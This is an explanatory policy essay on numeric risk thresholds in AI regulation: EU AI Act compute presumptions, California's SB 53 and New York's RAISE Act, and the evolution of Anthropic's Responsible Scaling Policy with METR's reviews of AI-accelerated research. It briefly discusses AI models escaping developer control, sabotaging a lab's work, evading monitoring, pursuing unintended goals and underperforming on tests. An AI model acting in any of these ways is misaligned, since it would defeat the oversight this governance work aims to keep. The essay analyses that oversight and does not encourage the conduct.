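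Similar doubts apply to the AI Act's whole approach to risk. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that the Act's proposal dealt with hard-to-quantify threats to human rights rather than scientifically measurable threats of physical harm. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. If rights are boundaries, a police force can't make discriminatory arrests acceptable by reducing their number, even though a manufacturer can make a toaster acceptable by reducing the rate of fires.

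Gasiola and colleagues think that regulators can respect such boundaries and still assess risk. Somebody has to sort AI systems unless they are all to face the same rules. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that assessors first ask how badly a system could interfere with rights, and estimate the probability only if the interference would be severe enough. If a system violated the core of a right, no purpose could outweigh the harm.

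They find this approach in the Act's ban on live face recognition by police in public places, which doesn't depend on how likely the system is to cause harm. The Act therefore prohibits a scan like the one at the station unless an exception applies. The exceptions mean the ban isn't absolute, but lawmakers, rather than the police, decided in advance which purposes could justify a scan.

### Ranking rights without scores

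Assessors can also rank rights by priority and write explicit rules for exceptions. *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a framework called DLRisk, which uses a formal logic of obligations where new facts can overturn a conclusion. The framework also identifies facts that set back, or "demote", a right and detects when rights conflict in a particular use of AI.

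Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, explain the reasoning behind this kind of approach and discuss police face recognition. Applied to the station, their reasoning could produce three rules:

- The police may not scan travellers' faces.
- They may do so if the scan clearly improves public safety and no less intrusive method would work.
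- They may not do so, even then, if the system discriminates against a minority.

If the police show a clear safety benefit and have no alternative, the second rule overrides the first. If an audit later finds that the system misidentifies people from one ethnic group far more often than others, the third rule overrides the second and the police have to stop using it. Nobody has to give the discrimination a score, and a traveller can see which fact changed the answer.

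People still have to decide what counts as a clear benefit and write the exceptions. A ranking also protects a right less than it may seem to. In one example, a developer trains an AI system on patients' records without their consent to fight a deadly pandemic. The ranking puts privacy above public health, but using the records works against privacy, so the rules move down the list and select public health. They would give the same result for any use that worked against privacy, if public health came next on the list. A separate proportionality analysis has to justify setting privacy aside.

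Ferrigno and colleagues use numbers again when they combine several uses of a system. In a list of *y* rights, the right in position *x* counts for *y*/*x* points. The method adds the points for rights that the rules select and subtracts the points for rights that a use demotes. In the pandemic example, selecting public health adds 2/2, or 1, and demoting privacy subtracts 2/1, or 2, for a total of −1.

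Suppose the developer could also train the system on the records of patients who had consented, and the rules selected privacy for that use. That use would score 2 alone but only 1 when combined with the emergency use, so under this method the developer should drop the emergency use, even though the rules had selected public health in the emergency. The scores also depend on the length of the list. Adding a third, less important right at the bottom would change the emergency total from −1 to −1.5, even if the system didn't affect that right at all. Like Alexy's points, these are not measurements, and their effects are harder to foresee than those of his.

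### Publishing the grades

If the police used Alexy's formula for the station, they could publish all six grades with a reason for each, which would meet the demand for a record that outsiders can check. They could support some grades with measurements, such as how often the system makes false matches and how often earlier scans found a suspect. But they couldn't determine by measurement whether scanning 50,000 people a day is a moderate or a serious intrusion. The result of 2 adds no evidence to the grades that produced it, and it doesn't mean that privacy is twice as important as safety.

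The police should also publish every change to a single grade that would alter the outcome. There are several in this case, so readers would know the decision was close. If independent assessors then split between "moderate" and "serious", more arithmetic wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They would have to argue about what constant surveillance does to people who have done nothing wrong, which is the kind of discussion Tsakyrakis wants courts to have.

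## Numeric triggers in AI law

Lawmakers who write rules for the most advanced AI models have to decide which models to cover, which harms to prevent, and how likely those harms may be before a company has to act. The EU, California and New York all base their choice of models on the number of operations used in training. The two states also set numeric thresholds for the harm, but none of the three has set one for its acceptable likelihood.

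| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations unless the provider shows otherwise, plus any that the Commission designates | Above 10^26 operations |
| Harm to prevent | Large-scale harm, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Acceptable likelihood | The provider sets it, and the Commission can object | The company sets it |

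### The EU's presumption

A provider can still sell a model that exceeds 10^25 operations, but the AI Act gives it extra duties to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Digital Omnibus amendments did not change the figure, as shown in the consolidated text of July 2026 reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

The Act targets models with "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute above the figure only creates a presumption that a model has them. A model below the figure belongs in the same class if tests show it has these abilities, so a provider can't escape the duties just by using less compute.

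Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, providers are expected to know in advance because they allocate computing power before training begins. A provider can argue for an exception when it submits the notification. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model would have a good argument. A developer whose model excels at hacking probably wouldn't, even with forty carefully vetted customers, because vetting doesn't change what the model can do.

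The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
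- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses in the EU
- the number of registered users

Most of these criteria are quantities, but the Annex gives them no weights and sets no total that a model must reach. Its one threshold is for reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Suppose Tern, the invented hacking model, took only 4 × 10^24 operations to train but had 12,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could presume a high impact from reach, but it would still have to decide whether Tern's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It would also have to hear the developer and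 give specific reasons, as the judgment about the Munich microscope requires.

The power to designate exists because compute is an incomplete measure of danger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

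The Act can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, but this is much easier when the threshold wrongly covers a model than when it misses a dangerous one. Providers have a strong incentive to tell the Commission about the first kind of mistake but little reason to report the second, so the Commission has to find the missed models itself. Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act confirms that the Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, once it becomes aware of it.

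### Measurable tiers and a safety margin

The Act doesn't define how much systemic risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a procedure for deciding this. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign can show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

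Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, providers set measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the provider has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous.

Providers must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

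The provider then has to apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for safeguards that people might get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose Tern's developer sets its next hacking tier at 60 points. Tern averages 52, but single runs have reached 55, and the developer thinks better tools could add another 5 points after release. A cautious developer would add those 5 points to the 55, get 60, and treat Tern as having reached the tier. A developer that started from the average and expected only 3 extra points would get 55 and keep its existing safeguards. Both could say they had used a margin, and the Commission would have to compare their reasons.

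Providers may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. Providers themselves choose the tiers, the margin and the rule that connects them to acceptability. They must also justify how that rule keeps the risk acceptable, without any outside definition of "acceptable". Providers of high-risk systems are in much the same position under Article 9, which requires that risk be "judged to be acceptable".

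The provider's judgement is not final, however. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and it can require them to restrict or recall a model. A weak justification could therefore be expensive for the provider if officials have the expertise to recognise it.

### California and New York put numbers on the harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, its most demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue threshold reflects the burden of compliance rather than the danger of the model, since a small company's model can do as much damage as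 a large one's.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

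The single-incident rule matters because AI may make many moderate crimes easier. Twenty separate cyberattacks causing $60 million of damage each would cost $1.2 billion in total, but none would meet the definition. Anterola and colleagues therefore caution against equating the statutory $1 billion with a yearly total of cybercrime losses.

The harm definition isn't a full risk threshold because it sets a severity but no probability, and the word "material" doesn't supply one. A company that accepts a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 60 people and a company that refuses anything above 0.001% could both comply with SB 53 by publishing their approaches and following them. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

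Once a company publishes its framework, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, so the company's own limits have some legal force. But this also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a breach of "no more than a 0.1% chance" is easier to prove than a breach of "appropriately low risk". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

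GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own practices while producing evidence for later laws. Its reasons are that companies have most of the technical knowledge and that early rules could lock in bad policies. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody can justify a limit on risk. It works only if government bodies verify what companies tell them, and New York City's experience with its hiring law shows that they may not.

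New York State came closer to setting a legal standard for release. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped this ban in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul that brought the act closer to California's SB 53. The amended act has the same compute figure and harm definition as SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

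### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The count seems to include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification to that effect by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan referred only to "most" models.

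The disclosure changes little in the EU. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is still at five times the threshold of 10^25. If a leading model used fewer than 10^25, it would no longer be presumed to have high impact capabilities, but its provider would still have the same duties, because a model that advances the frontier plainly has those capabilities.

Under California's SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, so the law would not require one for most of the Claude models that Kaplan described. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a competitor with an equally efficient model could choose not to. A company that had trained or begun training even one model above the threshold would still need a framework, but only for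 the models above it. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

New York's threshold will have the same gap from the day the law takes effect. Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's designation power, so officials who found a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could not bring it under these laws.

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by January 2027. The department can't change the figure itself, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment. The EU's procedure is quicker, at least on paper. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms become more efficient.

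As training becomes more efficient, capable models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If that happened every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, below even the EU's threshold.

The compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or 94 times the EU's threshold. GPT-4, from 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so it also exceeds the threshold, although it is far weaker than the best models of 2026. A single compute threshold can therefore include outdated models while missing capable new ones.

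Outsiders also struggle to check how much compute a model used. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on those estimates could have wrongly believed that SB 53 covered certain models.

### Compute as a cheap first filter

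Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still favour them, because a regulator can't test every model. Suppose companies release 500 general-purpose models in a year and a thorough hacking test costs €400,000, so that testing them all would cost €200 million. If a compute threshold narrowed the list to 40, the cost would fall to €16 million, and the developers of the other 460 would avoid a burden that their models probably didn't justify. A rough filter thus helps keep later measures from going further than necessary, as the proportionality test requires.

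Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* contains the criteria for California's yearly review, which partly favour compute. The department should prefer definitions that let developers find out before training whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A test score fails the first criterion because developers can't test a model before training it. Compute does well on the first two but is hard for outsiders to verify, as the estimates for Claude show.

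If crossing a compute threshold leads only to testing and paperwork, including a model needlessly costs some money, while a missed model may get no outside scrutiny at all. That is a reason to set the threshold low and let providers argue for an exemption, as the EU does. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, with no way to add a model that falls below it. Their duties are lighter, so including more models would cost companies relatively little, which makes the high threshold harder to defend. If the states lowered it to 10^25, the $500 million revenue line would still protect small developers from the heaviest duties.

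### Spending, loss and limits on speed

Some lawmakers have proposed thresholds based on spending instead of compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million over the previous year and put at least $5 million into one model. An efficient developer would find it harder to stay below $5 million than below 10^26 operations. But greater efficiency lowers costs as well as compute, so the $5 million threshold would go out of date too. It would also cover many expensive but harmless models.

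In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure closer to capability than compute is. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit would reflect a more efficient pretraining method, because the method would lower the loss.

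Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to using loss alone, since it leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a regulator would need a common sample to compare their results.

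Anthropic instead proposes combining measures of how the finished model performs on tests, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. Together, these measures would describe the danger better than any single figure, but somebody would have to decide what to do when they conflicted.

Other proposals would change who sets the acceptable level of risk. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations under which the state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training and release, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor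 without human input. These are recommendations, so SB 53 still leaves the level of risk to companies.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act in Congress adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. In December 2026, their newsletter, Transformer, also described a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Neither proposal is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

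Models may improve faster than people can learn to control them. A limit on the speed of improvement would address this danger, which a compute threshold does not. But it would restrict useful abilities as well as dangerous ones, so officials would have to explain why outside testing or closer monitoring wasn't enough.

They would then need a way to measure speed, and their choice of method could decide whether a model passes. Suppose the cap were three times the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview would have passed if the regulator measured Anthropic's progress from Claude Opus 4.5, but failed if it measured from the more recent Opus 4.6.

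## Anthropic's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The first version relied heavily on figures fixed in advance, and the company dropped several of them a year later. In 2026 it again set a numeric threshold, a doubling of the speed of AI progress. That November it concluded that it had met this threshold, although neither the company nor its outside reviewers could measure the speed precisely enough to be sure.

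### The sixfold buffer

The policy called each set of required safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model could show no dangerous abilities in one test and develop them before the next, so the 2023 version included a safety margin.

Staff measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. They had to test again after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. Each test also had to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 60 units, the warning should come at 10. A model with 9 units would pass, but staff would have to test it again by 36 units, and it would then trigger the warning well before reaching 60.

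This works only if testers know which result at 10 units predicts danger at 60. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It had also finished a round of tests three days late and changed its autonomy tests without amending the policy, as one reading of the policy required. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

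The three days hardly matter, but the missing techniques could have mattered more, because a model that isn't performing at its best can look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk.

The figures made some of these lapses easy to identify. If the rule had been to test "regularly", nobody could have shown that a test was three days late. But the three-month deadline also encouraged box-ticking. Anthropic, which wrote the rule, said the deadline had pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly or improving their methods. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility.

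### Arguments in place of fixed tests

The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months and removed both the sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic now had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this was because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger justified, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

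The obvious criticism is that the policy became more subjective. Outsiders could previously ask whether a test had a sixfold margin, but under the new version they could only ask whether the company's argument was convincing, and the company itself judged that. The company had also relaxed rules it had just failed to meet. However, nobody could measure the old buffer, so it wasn't protecting anyone.

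The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Crossing a threshold could therefore still stop the company's work, but deciding whether a model had crossed one now took more judgement. Karnofsky later described how much pressure this put on the people making the assessments.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the policy's third level, ASL-3, which brought in stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Earlier that month, the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, and that a few thieves would hardly affect that danger. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust its own standard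 just before it has to meet it.

A threshold can determine when a company activates a safeguard, but someone still has to check afterwards that the safeguard works. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

### "More subjective than we would like"

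Assessing AI's ability to do AI research was harder still. In March 2025, Anthropic had divided its threshold for this ability into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

By late that year, Anthropic's tests could barely distinguish between models. In a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that models were close to the top score on all of the company's AI research tests. Staff who used AI heavily reported that it had doubled their productivity, at the median. The critic suspected that this figure was inflated, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence that a dramatic acceleration wasn't imminent.

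On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with much the same danger. The company could take a similar precaution without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold, because writing a report is far less burdensome than stopping work.

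### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that evaluation science wasn't good enough to establish whether some models had passed its thresholds. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results weren't enough to argue strongly that they were dangerous. The large trial that Anthropic supported didn't resolve this, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

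Anthropic in effect took on the burden of proof when it activated ASL-3 anyway. A threshold can settle a decision despite poor evidence if everyone knows in advance which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments and competitors to act too, but it couldn't make a strong case to them while ambiguous results left it unsure itself. It also expected that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

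Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions. Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety, and it has to match their precautions.

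A good defence of the change is that a promise a company expects to break gives the public false comfort. But Anthropic also withdrew its most demanding commitment before having to honour it. The conditions for a delay will probably rarely be met, because AI companies keep their strongest models and many of their safety problems secret. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic still refers to thresholds but has removed most of what made them binding.

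The new approach depends on the quality of the risk reports. The evaluator METR (2026) examined part of the first one, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it knew of other evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough.

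### What "twice as fast" means

Version 3.0 also set a new threshold for automated research. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated AI progress, which the policy described as the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers noticed that this could mean AI doubling either the speed at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed at which models improve.

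The policy gives an example in which, in a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice that progress would be two normal years in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

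Researchers' own work would have to speed up even more. In a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, in a simple economic model labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is ten times.

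The April clarification therefore made a large difference to when Anthropic would meet the threshold. By the second quarter of 2026, its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that if the code was of similar quality, all the standard economic models implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed, but if Kwa was right, Anthropic had already passed the threshold under the reading it rejected. The company said publicly that the clarification didn't significantly alter the policy, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

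Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to address the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its normal speed without AI, and that AI brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the speed relative to what it would have been, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because the threshold was meant to detect self-reinforcing AI progress. It admitted that this had been difficult to define.

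Under the July wording, a dramatic acceleration has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

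Only the first part contains a limit, and applying it requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. The other parts depend on what someone considers plausible, substantial or likely.

### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, still described the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

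METR saw a private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

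The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but someone who read only that statement could just as easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A yes-or-no limit encourages this kind of wording because a company can report which side of the limit it is on without saying how close it is.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it by then. METR's criticism was therefore mainly that the public report had concealed how close the judgement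 was, and only secondarily that Anthropic might have judged wrongly.

### METR's estimate of the speed

METR published a broader investigation on the same day in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

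Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, for which testers can easily check the answers. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the result depended on how METR analysed the scores:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
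|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores that include other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is wider because it includes different choices of models and assumptions. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so statistics alone couldn't determine which to use.

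METR's figure also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. But if AI was already speeding up research in that earlier period, METR's figure is too low for Anthropic's threshold, which compares progress with a time before AI contributed much.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's earlier estimate of an acceleration of about 1.7 times rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models. Someone who followed only the public releases could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old speed.

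METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If progress had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times the old rate. That would not meet a rule requiring AI to double progress by itself, but Anthropic's rule requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

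Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a real concern when the danger is overly fast AI progress, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more for a particular redaction.

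METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the risk from AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. In November, METR had access to much more material but could show readers much less of it.

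### Why a range of 1.3 to 3 cannot settle a limit of 2

METR considered both 1.3 times and 3 times the old speed plausible. A company would make about sixteen months of progress in a year at the lower speed and three years of progress at the higher one. Anthropic's limit lies between the two.

METR didn't say how likely the true figure was to fall within this range. If we assume a 90% chance and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is just under 2, and there is about a 48% chance that Anthropic had passed the limit.

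METR would have needed a central estimate of about 1.4 or less to be 90% confident that the speed was below 2, and about 2.8 or more to be 90% confident that it was above 2. An estimate between 1.4 and 2.8 would not have supported either conclusion with that confidence. Even if METR had halved its uncertainty, this range would have run from about 1.7 to 2.4, with its estimate still near the middle.

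The verdict therefore depends on whether Anthropic has to show that it was below the limit or a critic has to show that it was above, since the evidence can't establish either. The policy leaves this to Anthropic to determine.

Anterola and colleagues proposed a limit of five times the earlier trend. The same data could easily show that progress is below that limit, since none of METR's figures comes close to it. But a regulator that chose this limit because it was easier to measure would allow much faster progress than the rate Anthropic considers dramatic.

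### A determination based on expected models

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

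On 10 November, five days after METR's papers, the company announced that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

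Cotra, who had seen only the redacted report, had already concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion with more information but for a different reason, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone had measured the speed more precisely.

It makes sense to let expectations count because a new model's test scores reflect research its developers did months earlier. If a company waited until the scores proved that progress had doubled, the faster research would already have been under way for some time. The warning in the 2023 policy was also meant to come before the danger and depended on a prediction. In 2024 Anthropic said it couldn't make that kind of prediction with confidence.

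The disadvantage is that outsiders can't test the determination. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The evidence it had redacted from METR's paper also included forecasts for future models. A company could use the same rule to declare a threshold met early out of caution, or to explain later that its expectations had changed.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for threats, running ambitious security projects, and testing more systematically whether its models behave as intended. It also plans to publish its progress and have an outside expert review it. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protection against the most powerful states, but doesn't commit to adopting them alone.

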